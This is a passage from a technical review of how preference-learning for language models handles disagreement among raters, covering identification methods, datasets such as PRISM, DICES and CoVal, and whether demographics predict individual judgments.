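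Shirali and colleagues show how to avoid asking people the same question twice. They prove that the usual estimators, which minimise an average error over the data, cannot recover from anonymous picks how much the reward gap between two responses varies across people. Recovering this variation becomes possible when each record contains two judgments by the same person, even on different prompts. The developer trains a model to predict the chance that one person picks particular responses in both comparisons, then applies it to a comparison paired with itself. This estimates the variance of p, which is a quarter of τ. The method avoids the problem of memory, but the model has to extrapolate to a case that may never occur in its training data.

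Shirali and his co-authors convert the variance of p into units of reward by dividing it by the squared slope of the logistic curve. This approximation works only for mild preferences. If half of the population prefers A by 1 unit and the other half prefers B by 1 unit, the true variance of the gap is 1 and the formula gives 0.85. If each half prefers its choice by 10 units, the true variance is 100 and the formula gives 4, because people who always pick the same response look the same in the data however strongly they prefer it. Repeated answers would show the college-advice company that its customers are firmly split on the Pell Grant, but not that the poorer students gain ten times as much as the richer ones lose.

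Even the rough estimate of variance can be useful. In a small simulation with three types of user, standard direct preference optimization favoured a compromise response, although the highest average reward lay towards either extreme. Adding a correction based on the estimated variance moved the policy towards the extremes.

### Letting raters decline to choose

An option to abstain can distinguish people who are unsure from people who have no preference, which repeated questions cannot do because both groups contradict themselves half the time. If raters abstain whenever they have no preference, the share who abstain is α, and the difference between the shares picking A and B is μ. The table shows what each method would find in the three situations that could produce a 50–50 split.

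| | Two raters disagree | One rater gives different answers | Raters abstain when allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is unsure | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Firmly divided | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Abstention alone cannot distinguish unsure raters from firmly divided ones, so a developer needs both methods to tell all three worlds apart. Each method still limits the possible values of what it cannot measure. In the example with 40% and 15%, someone who tosses a coin contradicts themselves half the time, so α can be at most 0.3, twice the 15% rate at which raters contradict themselves.

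An abstention can mean that the responses are equally good, that they are too different in kind to compare, or that the rater objects to the question. Saravanan and colleagues show that a single "no preference" button records only the total number of abstentions, so a developer who wants to distinguish these reasons needs separate buttons. Asking the same raters twice with the option available also shows whether some people habitually abstain, and whether those people lean differently from the rest when they do choose. A rater with a mild preference might abstain to save effort, which would make the estimate of α too high.

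The variance τ covers any lasting difference between raters, including differences in how they read the instructions. If half the raters think "helpful" means short and the other half think it means thorough, τ will be high even if they would all want the same answer for themselves. In that case, the developer should rewrite the instructions before considering personalisation.

### Why a wider range of prompts doesn't help

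Developers usually have thousands of different comparisons, but even together these can fail to reveal what a single comparison hides if each person makes only one binary comparison, as Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*. Like Aouad and colleagues, they treat a person's reward as a weighted sum of a response's features. Here, β is the person's weights and d is the difference in features between A and B.

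Suppose that half of the population has weights β and the other half has the opposite weights, −β. Then

P(A preferred to B) = ½ σ(β·d) + ½ σ(−β·d) = ½

The earlier comparison of indifference with polarisation used the same arithmetic for one pair of responses. Here the arithmetic holds for every pair and every β, including zero. So whatever prompts and responses the developer chooses, a population split between two strongly opposed camps produces the same data as one in which nobody cares about any feature.

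The problem also arises with uneven splits. For any set of weights, the results of binary comparisons depend only on how far the people with those weights outnumber the people with the opposite weights. Suppose that in a divided population, 60% of people like warmth and 40% dislike it just as much, while in an indifferent population, 20% like warmth and 80% don't care. In both populations, people who like warmth outnumber those who dislike it by 20 percentage points, so every pair of responses gives the same result. A developer planning to make a chatbot warmer would want to know which population it serves, since the change would annoy 40% of the divided population and nobody in the indifferent one.

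### Choosing among three

Adding a third response distinguishes a population divided over warmth from one indifferent to it. Suppose that A is warm, B is neutral and C is cold, with warmth scores of 1, 0 and −1, and that people who care about warmth give it a weight of 2 or −2. When people choose among all three, the probability of picking a response is e raised to its reward, divided by the sum of e raised to each of the three rewards. This extends the Bradley–Terry formula to more than two options.

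| | Divided (60% like warmth, 40% dislike it) | Indifferent (20% like warmth, 80% don't care) |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 57.6% | 57.6% |
| B beats C | 57.6% | 57.6% |
| A beats C | 59.6% | 59.6% |
| A picked from three | 52.6% | 44.0% |
| B picked from three | 11.7% | 29.0% |
| C picked from three | 35.6% | 27.0% |

In the divided population, almost everyone prefers an extreme response, so few people pick the neutral one, whereas people who don't care pick it a third of the time. The neutral response's share of picks therefore shows how many people hold strong, opposing views, which no pairwise result can show.

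Chidambaram and colleagues draw on a 2012 theorem by the economist Jeremy Fox and his co-authors, under which choices among three or more options determine the whole distribution of β, even if each person makes only one choice. The theorem has several conditions:

- The reward is a weighted sum of known features, and people choose according to the formula above.
- Extreme weights are rare enough for the distribution's averages, variances and higher moments to pin it down. Common distributions such as the bell curve satisfy this.
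- The features vary freely and continuously, including around zero, so that the data contain enough different combinations.
- The options that people see do not depend on their weights.

The last condition is plausible when a developer assigns prompts to paid raters at random. It is much less plausible when users write their own prompts, because those who want comfort tend to write different prompts from those who want a list of steps. Nobody knows every feature that matters in a piece of text, and Chidambaram and her co-authors leave more general reward models as an open question. The theorem also assumes unlimited data and doesn't establish how many choices a developer would need.

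Some developers already collect suitable data but then lose the useful information in it. OpenAI's contractors for InstructGPT ranked several responses at once. When a developer splits such rankings into separate pairs, a divided population again looks the same as an indifferent one.

*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar result without using features. In its model, each response's utility follows a bell curve across people, and the utilities of different responses can be correlated, as they probably are for two brisk lists. These correlations let a developer predict a person's next choice from their earlier ones. With three or more responses, infinitely many sets of averages and correlations fit any pairwise data equally well. For example, if all responses have the same average utility, every pair splits 50–50 whatever the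 correlations are. Data on which of three responses people like best determine both the averages and the correlations, except for the scale's zero point and unit, which no choice data can determine.

The number of judgments needed grows with the square of the number of responses, because every pair of responses has to appear together in enough sets of three. Halving the error takes about four times as many judgments. Collecting that many is manageable for a menu of 100 dishes but not for the open-ended answers of a language model, unless the developer describes the answers by a modest number of features.

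Cherapanamjeri and his co-authors tested the approach by using a person's ranking of four items to predict which of two other items that person preferred. In one simulated population with equal average utilities and strong correlations, a model trained on pairs was right 50% of the time, no better than chance, while a model trained on choices among three was right 79% of the time. The gains on real data were much smaller. On one set of sushi rankings, the model trained on choices among three reached 68%, compared with 65% for the same model trained on pairs and 66% for a standard model that ignores correlations. On film ratings, it mostly matched the standard model. The researchers attribute this to strong average preferences, since knowing one person's tastes adds little when most people prefer the same films.

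The correlations mattered more in choosing a two-item menu. The standard model recommended two kinds of tuna, which tend to please the same people. The model with correlations replaced one of them with sea urchin, which divides opinion but appeals to people who care less for tuna. An assistant that offers a user two draft answers faces a similar choice.

### Detecting disagreement without new data

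A developer with only anonymous pairs can still look for signs of disagreement by making assumptions about its shape. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning in 2023. Instead of one score per response, the reward model estimates a distribution of scores. In the simpler version, this is a bell curve with mean μ(a) and standard deviation s(a) for each response a, and

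P(a preferred to b) = Φ( (μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²) )

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. (Here μ is a response's average score, not the aggregate direction.) Another version replaces the bell curve with probabilities for a fixed set of evenly spaced scores.

The method estimates the spread of a response's scores from its results against many rivals. A response whose average score is one unit above a rival's wins 92% of the time if both have a standard deviation of 0.5. If the higher-scoring response has a standard deviation of 2 instead, it wins only 69% of the time. The method therefore estimates a wide spread for a response that beats weak rivals less often than expected and also loses to strong ones less often than expected.

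A summary figure, r², measures how much of the total variation in scores comes from differences between responses:

r² = variance of the average scores / (variance of the average scores + average variance within responses)

A low r² suggests that something missing from the model's input affects the judgments. Siththaranjan et al. tested this on a public Anthropic dataset in which raters judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness.

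| Training data | r² with bell curves | r² with fixed scores |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness judgments | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness judgments | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both combined | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions gave the lowest figure for the combined data, although the model never received the criterion behind each judgment. The researchers also used the spread to make a reward model more cautious by scoring each response at the bottom 1% of its distribution. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, a standard reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. The cautious version with fixed scores did so 13% of the time but was two percentage points less accurate on ordinary helpfulness judgments.

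Distributional preference learning is still limited by anonymous data, because it gives the same output for any two populations that produce the same comparisons. A wide spread in its scores could come from lasting differences between people, momentary noise or forced picks. The method also assumes that the scores of two responses vary independently, although a real person brings the same tastes to both. The size of r² depends heavily on the shape assumed for the score distribution. One version of the method gave 0.53 for data with mixed criteria, while the other gave 0.53 for data with a single criterion. A developer can therefore compare datasets under one version but shouldn't read much into the number itself. The method is most useful as an inexpensive way to find responses worth asking about repeatedly.

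### Knowing the types and knowing a person's type

Even a developer with a perfect estimate of the distribution can't be sure what a particular user prefers. If 60% of people like warmth and 40% dislike it, the developer knows only that a new user has a 60% chance of liking it. To make a better prediction, the developer needs some information about that user.

Several judgments from the same rater can provide both kinds of knowledge. Chidambaram and colleagues combine direct preference optimization with expectation–maximization (EM), a standard method for finding hidden groups in data. The developer chooses a number of types, makes one copy of the language model for each, and then alternates between two steps:

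1. For each rater, calculate the probability of belonging to each type, given that type's estimated share of the population and how well its model predicts all of the rater's choices.
2. Update the shares, and retrain each model on everyone's choices, with each rater's choices weighted by their probability of belonging to that type.

Suppose two types of rater are equally common, and one picks the brisk answer 75% of the time and the other 25%. After one brisk pick, a rater has a 75% chance of belonging to the type that favours brisk answers. After four brisk picks out of five, the chance is about 96%, or odds of 27 to one. For someone who has made no picks, the developer has only the population shares, so the chance is still 50%.

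The published tests suggest the types are hard to recover from little data. In one, each simulated person had one of three personalities, two of them exact opposites, and made a single choice. With choices between two options, the best trained model correctly predicted the opposed personalities' preferences 52% and 55% of the time, and with choices among three, 58% of the time for both. Models trained on plentiful data labeled with the true personalities reached 76% and 77%. For the third personality, a single model for everyone did slightly better than either version.

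In another test, simulated people from four countries each answered 32 questions. The separate models were more accurate than a single model for two countries and less accurate for the other two, by at most three percentage points in each case. The researchers also gave the method some help by matching each group with whichever model suited it best. A deployed system would have to work out which model to use for each user.

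The method has other weaknesses. The developer has to choose the number of types, although real preferences probably vary by degrees. The procedure can settle on a poor solution if it starts from a poor guess. Shirali and colleagues also point out that identifying the types requires further assumptions. A developer who must deploy one model for everybody also needs a rule for combining the separate models, such as one that limits the largest loss to any type.

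With enough varied comparisons from one person, a developer could estimate that person's weights directly, without using types. Chidambaram and her co-authors show that this takes at least as many different comparisons as there are weights, which is feasible for five features but not for the thousands a language model might use.

### What a dataset has to record

The easiest information to add is a code that links judgments by the same rater. It requires no extra judgments, and it can be random instead of a name. It still reduces privacy, since a long list of someone's judgments can reveal a good deal about them, especially on political or personal topics.

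Repeated questions cost more, but a developer needs them for only part of the data. For example, a developer with 10,000 comparisons, each judged once, could pay for two more judgments on 1,000 of them, one by a second rater and one repeat by the first. This would add 2,000 judgments, or 20%. If the disagreement rates were 40% between raters and 15% between a rater's own answers, the developer would estimate the average τ across those 1,000 comparisons as 0.5, give or take about 0.08. Splitting the same sample into ten topics would widen the margin of error for each topic to about 0.24.

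Measuring disagreement on one particular comparison takes far more data. Saravanan and colleagues simulated a developer who had to decide whether to ignore the disagreement, personalise or ask for more information. The developer had 512 ordinary judgments of each comparison, plus up to 64 repeated pairs and 64 judgments with an option to abstain, and reliably made the right decision only when using all three. Their mathematical guarantee is much more conservative. For one comparison in that simulation, it requires about 36,000 ordinary judgments, 9,000 repeated pairs and 570 judgments with the option to abstain to ensure a 95% chance of the right decision.

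Letting raters abstain reduces the number of picks. If 30% of raters abstain, the developer pays for ten judgments to get seven picks, although the three missing picks might have been nearly random. Asking raters to choose among three responses instead of two gives them 50% more to read, but each choice shows that one response beat two others. The developer has to store all three responses in one record.

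All of these records describe raters. A user who has never rated anything has no code in the dataset and no earlier answers, so matching that user to a type requires at least a few answers from them or some other characteristic that predicts their preferences.

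## How much raters and users actually differ

Collecting a few answers from every user is worthwhile only if people differ from one another in lasting ways. Evidence on this comes from how often different people disagree about the same responses and how often one person contradicts their own earlier judgment. Several datasets measure disagreement between people, but data on self-contradiction is scarce because developers rarely ask a rater to judge the same responses twice.

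### Several raters on the same responses

For ordinary requests to a chatbot, *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives detailed figures. The researchers released the individual judgments behind two datasets whose makers had published only pooled labels. In MultiPref, four raters compared the responses in each of about 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored both responses in each of about 12,000 pairs for helpfulness, from 1 to 5. (HelpSteer2's public version had also left out the pairs with the most disagreement.)

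Raters took opposite sides on 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. These figures exclude pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. On 11% of the MultiPref pairs and 15% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, one rater strongly preferred one response while another strongly preferred the other.

Disagreement rates depend on how many people judge each pair of responses. If three quarters of a population prefer response A, two raters disagree 37.5% of the time, but a panel of four contains at least one dissenter 68% of the time. The 39% for MultiPref is therefore not comparable with the 27% disagreement among OpenAI's contractors for InstructGPT.

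Some agreement also happens by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. A version that gives partial credit for near misses was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2, both low. Agreement can be higher on narrower tasks. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a dataset about how AI agents handle personal information, reports that raters agreed on the better response 78% of the time, with a kappa of 0.61. They agreed almost as often, 76% of the time, on whether a response had left something out. But they marked only 16.5% of responses that way, and two people marking responses at random at that rate would agree 72% of the time, so the kappa was only 0.12.

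People also disagree about safety. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 people in the United States judge the same 350 conversations, in each of which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. The researchers then removed 19 of the raters for careless work. About 22% of the conversations concerned race, 14% politics and 10% gender. The researchers counted a rater as calling a conversation unsafe if they answered yes to any of 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and similar concerns.

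Of the 36,400 ratings, about 60% were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure. Aroyo and her co-authors also report a high level of disagreement on individual conversations, which these totals don't show. The majority's verdict differed from that of in-house safety experts on 34% of conversations. In nearly all of those cases, the expert saw a danger that the majority didn't. The experts write the guidelines for such ratings, so some of the gap may come from their knowing the company's policy better.

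Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they could not yet separate sincere differences of belief from rater error, poor task design and unclear conversations. The 104 judgments of each conversation don't solve that problem, because each rater judged a conversation only once.

### What the disagreements are about

To find the causes of disagreement, Zhang, Wang and their co-authors read samples of the disputed pairs and sorted them into ten categories. A pair could fall into several categories, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

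| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request, with each response taking it differently | 20% | 22% |
| Errors, including invented facts | 14% | 24% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical depth | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
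| One response refuses, the other complies | 5% | 4% |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |

Little of this disagreement concerns values in the everyday sense. In one disputed pair, the responses discussed whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one in 356 words and the other in 53. In another, the user had asked the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response described itself as robust and scalable, and the other displayed a command prompt. A model could settle that case by asking what the user wanted, without knowing anything about their values. Moral and political views probably enter mostly through safety and refusals, which were common causes of disagreement only in MultiPref.

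Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from raters' individual preferences and not from their mistakes. The table is better evidence against mistakes than it is for individual preferences. A researcher can see that two responses differ in length, but not whether the rater who chose the shorter one would choose it again next week. The researchers also agreed only moderately about the causes, with a kappa of about 0.6.

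Ambiguity and lasting differences between raters can also overlap. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on rater disagreement, groups the sources of disagreement into the material, the task and the people, and notes that they interact. For instance, people from different groups may read an ambiguous sentence in systematically different ways. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) examines what a pooled preference measures when several responses to a prompt are acceptable. In that case, raters who would be content with any of those responses can appear to disagree because they are forced to choose one.

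### What people can choose from

PRISM was the first large dataset to link people's ratings of AI responses to a detailed profile of each person. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Participants wrote their own prompts, received answers from up to four models and rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a hidden score from 1 to 100. The researchers asked each participant for two conversations about anything, two about something that reflected their values, and two about something controversial. Abortion, gender and the Israel–Palestine conflict were common topics in the controversial conversations, while recipes and travel were typical of the unrestricted ones.

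Participants in PRISM wrote their own prompts, so the dataset offers only indirect evidence of how often people disagree about the same pair of responses. In the representative American sample, the most popular model had a 45% chance of getting the top score when shown with three others chosen at random, compared with 25% by pure chance. It still lost more than half the time, but that figure reflects differences between prompts and momentary noise as well as differences between people. Kirk and colleagues also looked for groups of people who had asked the same thing, such as seven religious and seven irreligious participants who asked whether God exists. Preferences still differed in these groups, although not everyone in them had seen answers from the same models.

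Length, formatting and refusals explained only 6% of the variation in PRISM's scores. This seems to contradict the table of causes above, but PRISM instructed every model to keep its answers to 50 words, so raters had no 356-word answers to disagree about.

The same thing can happen with values. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed nationally representative samples totaling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four responses to each. Three were hand-picked to cover a range of values, with one at each end and a balanced one in between, and the fourth was a language model's standard answer. Most prompts concerned two dimensions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular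 ones, and the other from valuing economic and physical security to valuing self-expression.

In all five countries, people's average choices clustered around the balanced answer, but a substantial share fell clearly into each of the four combinations of values. Some of that spread is noise. If the prompts were split evenly across the dimensions, each person made only about seven choices on each. If everyone had chosen at random among the three hand-picked responses, a quarter of people would still have had an average at least 0.2 from the middle of a 0-to-1 scale.

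The 21 language models tested varied far less. Their English answers were almost all secular and favoured self-expression, and only 41% of people scored within the region the models covered. When the researchers generated sets of four answers in the usual way, by sampling repeatedly from a model, only 15% of the sets included a traditional answer. Suppose a religious user and a secular user both write that they are struggling with a loss. If all four answers are secular, the two users may well agree on the best one, and the dataset will record a consensus even though they would have disagreed if one answer had mentioned faith.

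Asking a single model to write four responses that represented diverse values raised the share of sets with a traditional answer to 60%. Models trained on the usual sets barely moved towards the values the researchers were trying to teach, while models fine-tuned on the varied sets beat the original model in roughly 70 to 90% of comparisons. A language model both picked the preferred responses and judged the results, so these tests show what models can learn from the data but don't measure what people want.

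Zhang, Milli and colleagues then used the varied sets to build the Community Alignment dataset. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries, and at least ten people judged each of 2,582 shared prompts. The varied responses make differences in values easier to find, but people probably disagree more often in this dataset than they would about a typical chatbot's answers, because any rate of disagreement depends on the responses offered as well as the people choosing.

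### The same person, asked again

The best recent test of consistency had people judge answers to their own questions. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), users compared answers that ChatGPT-style models had written with and without access to personal information about them. Three days later, ten of the users repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 68% of the time. The figure was 74% when they had originally called one response "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better".

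Someone who picks their favourite four times in five will give different answers 32% of the time when asked twice, which matches the overall figure. If every change was a switch to the other response, even a perfect model of each user could have predicted at most 80% of their choices. But the 75 comparisons came from only ten people, and the margin of error on the 68% is at least 11 percentage points.

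Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found 683 cases in the PRISM dataset in which one person had rated two nearly identical exchanges. The two scores were at least 15 points apart in 136 of these cases (20%), and in 44 of the 136 the prompt, response and model were exactly the same. They judged that 25 of those 44 were "non-attitudes", answers from people who had no real opinion to report. One participant rated the reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers classed another 14 as preferences constructed on the spot, such as ratings of 87 and 54 for the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model.

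The researchers made these classifications by interpreting the content, and the 44 cases were inconsistent by definition, so the results don't show how common non-attitudes are. A person's score can also change without their preference changing. PRISM participants scored each answer next to up to three others, on a slider without visible numbers. The same greeting could get a lower score when it appeared next to a better one, even if the person's ranking of the two stayed the same.

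Ratings also depend on how a prompt is worded. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, Ghafouri and his co-authors compared ratings of prompts that meant the same thing. About 71% of the paired ratings were within 15 points of each other, but 17% were more than 30 points apart. One person rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor's safety controls 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

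A developer might respond by removing inconsistent raters. In PluriHarms, doing so changed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts, because the less consistent raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency biases the pooled result towards permissiveness. Another possible explanation is that someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has much less room to be inconsistent than someone with more moderate views. Filtering by consistency could therefore remove a lenient minority along with the noise.

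### What free-text answers add

Before talking to any model, PRISM participants described in their own words how an AI system should behave. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, sorted all 1,500 answers by the values participants mentioned. About half (49%) asked for truthfulness, the most common value, and fewer than a quarter asked for each of the others.

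People who asked for truthfulness didn't all want the same thing. Most wrote only words such as "factual" or "accurate". Among those who said more, some wanted every side of a question to form their own view, some wanted cited sources or expert consensus, and some wanted unpopular claims that they thought political correctness suppressed. If a model reported the expert consensus on a disputed medical claim, it could satisfy those who wanted that consensus, but those who objected to political correctness might call the same answer censorship.

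On some topics, people disagreed directly. Of the 229 who mentioned whether AI should seem human, 57% were in favour, 33% were against and the rest had mixed views. Of the 162 who mentioned guardrails (limits on what a model will say or do), 65% wanted them and 23% objected. Many answers also included conditions. People wrote that a model should never sound human unless asked to, or should avoid abusive language unless the user requests it. People can't state such a rule by choosing between two responses, although comparisons across many different prompts could reveal part of it.

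These percentages show what participants mentioned unprompted, not what they would endorse if asked. When the PRISM survey asked directly about factuality, the average rating of its importance was in the high 80s out of 100, with little spread, so even the half who didn't mention truth generally considered it important. Participants disagreed much more about whether an AI system should reflect their own values, with an average rating of 54 and a standard deviation of 26. Coding the free-text answers also required judgment, and two people who independently coded a tenth of them had a kappa of 0.49.

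Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also checked the facts in 50 PRISM conversations. Twelve responses contained factual claims, and nine of those had at least one error, typically a slightly wrong number or an invented book attributed to a real author. In two cases, the user had chosen the answer with the most errors. Two cases are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they show how a person's choice can conflict with their stated values. A user who wants the truth but misses a mistake supplies a comparison that rewards the mistake. Another participant, who cared about vaccine safety, dismissed accurate answers as propaganda.

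The newer *CoVal* dataset (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) records both people's choices and their reasons. About 1,000 people who could read English, recruited by OpenAI in 19 countries, ranked four responses to each contested prompt they were given. They also rated criteria for a good answer from −10 to 10 and could add their own. The dataset has 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria, many of which conflict. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to leave out moral or religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and another was to include relevant Islamic context.

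### Noise or lasting differences

The case for using the average is strongest for everyday requests. Much of the disagreement about these requests concerns length, formatting and unclear questions, and people often reverse their own judgments within days, especially when their preference was slight. If these factors explain most of the disagreement between raters, averaging their judgments removes noise, and clearer instructions or a clarifying question would remove much of the disagreement that remains.

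The consistency test does limit how large lasting differences could be. On any comparison, two randomly chosen raters disagree at most half the time. If raters contradicted themselves 32% of the time, as the ChatGPT users did, at most 18 percentage points of their disagreement could come from stable differences. Then τ, the previous section's measure of persistent disagreement, could be no higher than 0.36 on its scale from 0 to 1. But a τ of 0.36 would still fit a deeply divided population, in which two equal halves prefer different responses and each half picks its favourite four times in five.

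A disagreement also doesn't have to be about values to last. Someone who always wants short answers has a stable preference that the average won't reflect. *Diverging Preferences* shows that length divides raters more than anything else, but it doesn't measure how firmly each rater holds their preference about length.

Large differences in values are most likely over religion, guardrails and human-like behaviour. People volunteer opposite wishes about these topics, and the five-country survey found a wide range of choices in every country. However, the datasets that show this most clearly were designed to elicit disagreement. PRISM asked for personal values or controversy in two thirds of its conversations, DICES used deliberate provocations, and CoVal used contested prompts. They show that people differ on such topics, but not how often a typical user's requests involve them. Value-laden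 questions also produced most of the preferences that Ghafouri and his co-authors identified as formed on the spot, so principles that appear to clash may be less settled than they look.

In CoVal's follow-up test, Hitzig and colleagues turned the pooled criteria into a score and used it to predict how 982 people would rank new responses to 140 of the prompts. The score matched the crowd's combined ordering of two responses about 75% of the time, but an individual's ordering only a little over 60%. All the new responses were rewrites of one popular answer, so many of the choices were probably close. Averaging cancels out both momentary noise and lasting differences between people, so the gap between the two figures would appear whichever was more common.

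## Demographic groups as a stand-in for individuals

A developer may know a user's age, sex or country but none of the user's past choices. A common shortcut is to estimate what a demographic group prefers and apply that estimate to each of its members. Developers who record their raters' demographic details can count each group's choices without an assumption such as coarsening at random. But even a perfectly accurate group rate may reveal little about what any one member prefers.

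### Variance within and between groups

Suppose two groups of equal size choose between responses A and B, and 60% of the first group and 40% of the second choose A. The overall split is 50–50, so someone who knows nothing about a user will guess that user's choice correctly half the time. Someone who knows the user's group can guess A for the first group and B for the second, and will be right 60% of the time.

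In the same example, if a choice of A counts as 1 and a choice of B as 0, the variance of a choice is p(1 − p), where p is the share choosing A. This variance is 0.25 for the whole population and 0.24 within each group. The remaining 0.01 is the variance between the groups, since each group's rate differs from the overall rate by 0.1, and 0.1² is 0.01.

total variance (0.25) = variance within groups (0.24) + variance between groups (0.01)

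Here, the between-group share of the variance, called η² (eta-squared), is 0.01/0.25, or 4%. Two people from the same group disagree 48% of the time, and two from different groups disagree 52% of the time.

With 1,000 people in each group, the 20-point gap would be about nine times its standard error, which is overwhelming evidence that the groups differ, but it would still be a poor guide to any one person. For a developer to predict members' choices correctly 90% of the time from their group, the groups would have to split 90–10 and 10–90, which would raise η² to 64%. Sometimes a real group difference doesn't change the developer's guesses at all. If 75% of one group and 55% of the other choose A, guessing A for everybody is best, and is right 65% of the time whether or not the developer knows the user's group.

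A share of 4% does not prove that other information would predict better. Suppose every member of the first group picks A six times in ten, every member of the second picks it four times in ten, and all other variation is momentary noise. A person's earlier answer would then match their next one only 52% of the time, while a guess based on their group would be right 60% of the time. Now suppose instead that two thirds of the first group and one third of the second favour A, and everyone picks their favourite four times in five. An earlier answer would then match the next one 68% of the time. The group rates are 60% and 40% in both cases, so only data on individuals can distinguish them.

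In real surveys, the share of variation that groups explain is often about this small. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) found that in data from the US General Social Survey, people's political views explained about 10% of the variation in attitudes to gender roles and about 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Wang, 2026) used the European Social Survey, which covers 30 countries. Within a country, five demographic facts about a person together had a correlation of 0.21 with the person's answers, so they explained about 4% of the variance, as in the 60–40 example.

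### What a rater's group adds to a rater's record

Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, ran an early direct test of whether group membership helps to predict individual judgments. They used 111,780 ratings of online comments by 5,002 people in the United States, about 22 ratings each, and tried to predict whether a particular rater would call a particular comment toxic. They compared three models:

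- In the baseline, one shared language model reads the comment, and each rater has a separate final layer trained on that rater's own judgments.
- The group model adds a layer that all members of a group share, such as everyone aged 25 to 34.
- The shuffled model has the same extra layers but assigns raters to groups at random, keeping the groups' relative sizes. It shows whether an improvement comes from the demographic information or only from having a larger model.

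The researchers tested gender, age, education and sexual orientation separately. They scored predictions by macro-average F1, a measure of accuracy that weights rare and common labels equally. For men, the baseline scored 68.0, the group model 67.7 and the shuffled model 67.6. For women, the scores were 62.2, 62.3 and 62.4. No difference between the models was statistically significant for any group.

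The baseline already included each rater's own judgments, and adding group membership to them produced no detectable improvement. Group membership could still help when a rater's judgments aren't available, and Orlikowski and colleagues accept that it can be useful as a starting estimate. They also expected it to help more with material about the groups themselves, such as homophobic comments, than with toxicity in general.

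The follow-up, *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025), tested predictions for new raters as well as known ones. It combined five datasets, in which 2,614 people gave 147,648 ratings of intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3, an open-weight language model with 8 billion parameters, using the kind of output layer found in reward models. Some versions received only the text, while others also received the rater's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an arbitrary number identifying the rater, or both.

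For new texts judged by known raters, the four attributes gave a small but consistent improvement on all five tasks. The identifying number gave a much larger improvement, and adding the attributes to it made no substantial difference. For new raters, neither the attributes nor the number gave more than a negligible improvement over the text alone. The number couldn't help with raters who weren't in the training data, but the attributes should have helped if the model had learned how, say, older women rate emails.

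The researchers explained this by comparing raters who had a unique combination of attributes with those who shared a common one. In the intimacy data, the most common combination belonged to only 16 of the 261 raters, and many combinations belonged to one person. The attributes helped most when a rater's combination was unique and gave no consistent benefit when many raters shared it. The model had apparently used the profile to identify individual raters and recall their habits, and had learned little about the groups they belonged to.

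Another explanation is that people with rare profiles have unusual experiences that affect their ratings more strongly. The data can't rule this out, because a person with a unique profile can't appear among both the training raters and the new ones. Orlikowski and colleagues think it more likely that the model uses profiles as name tags, since ID numbers worked even better. They also note that in earlier work on several such datasets, raters' characteristics explained less than 10% of the variance, so there may have been little group pattern to learn. A developer who gets better predictions from more detailed groups should therefore check whether the model has learned about the groups or only identified the raters.

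### Testing on people the model has never met

A deployed system mostly serves people who supplied none of its training data. *PERSEVAL* (Lo, Casola and colleagues, 2025) provides a testing framework for this situation. It separates the raters whose judgments train a model from the users in the test set. It also calculates a score for each user before averaging, so users with many judgments don't dominate the result.

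The framework varies what information the model gets about each user. The table shows overall F1 scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, for a small fine-tuned model on DICES, the dataset of chatbot conversations that raters judged for safety.

| Information about the user | Conversations absent from training | Conversations other raters had judged in training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.340 | 0.440 |
| Demographic traits | 0.400 | 0.453 |
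| Traits and a few of the user's own judgments | 0.420 | 0.457 |
| Identifying number and a few of the user's own judgments | 0.434 | 0.456 |

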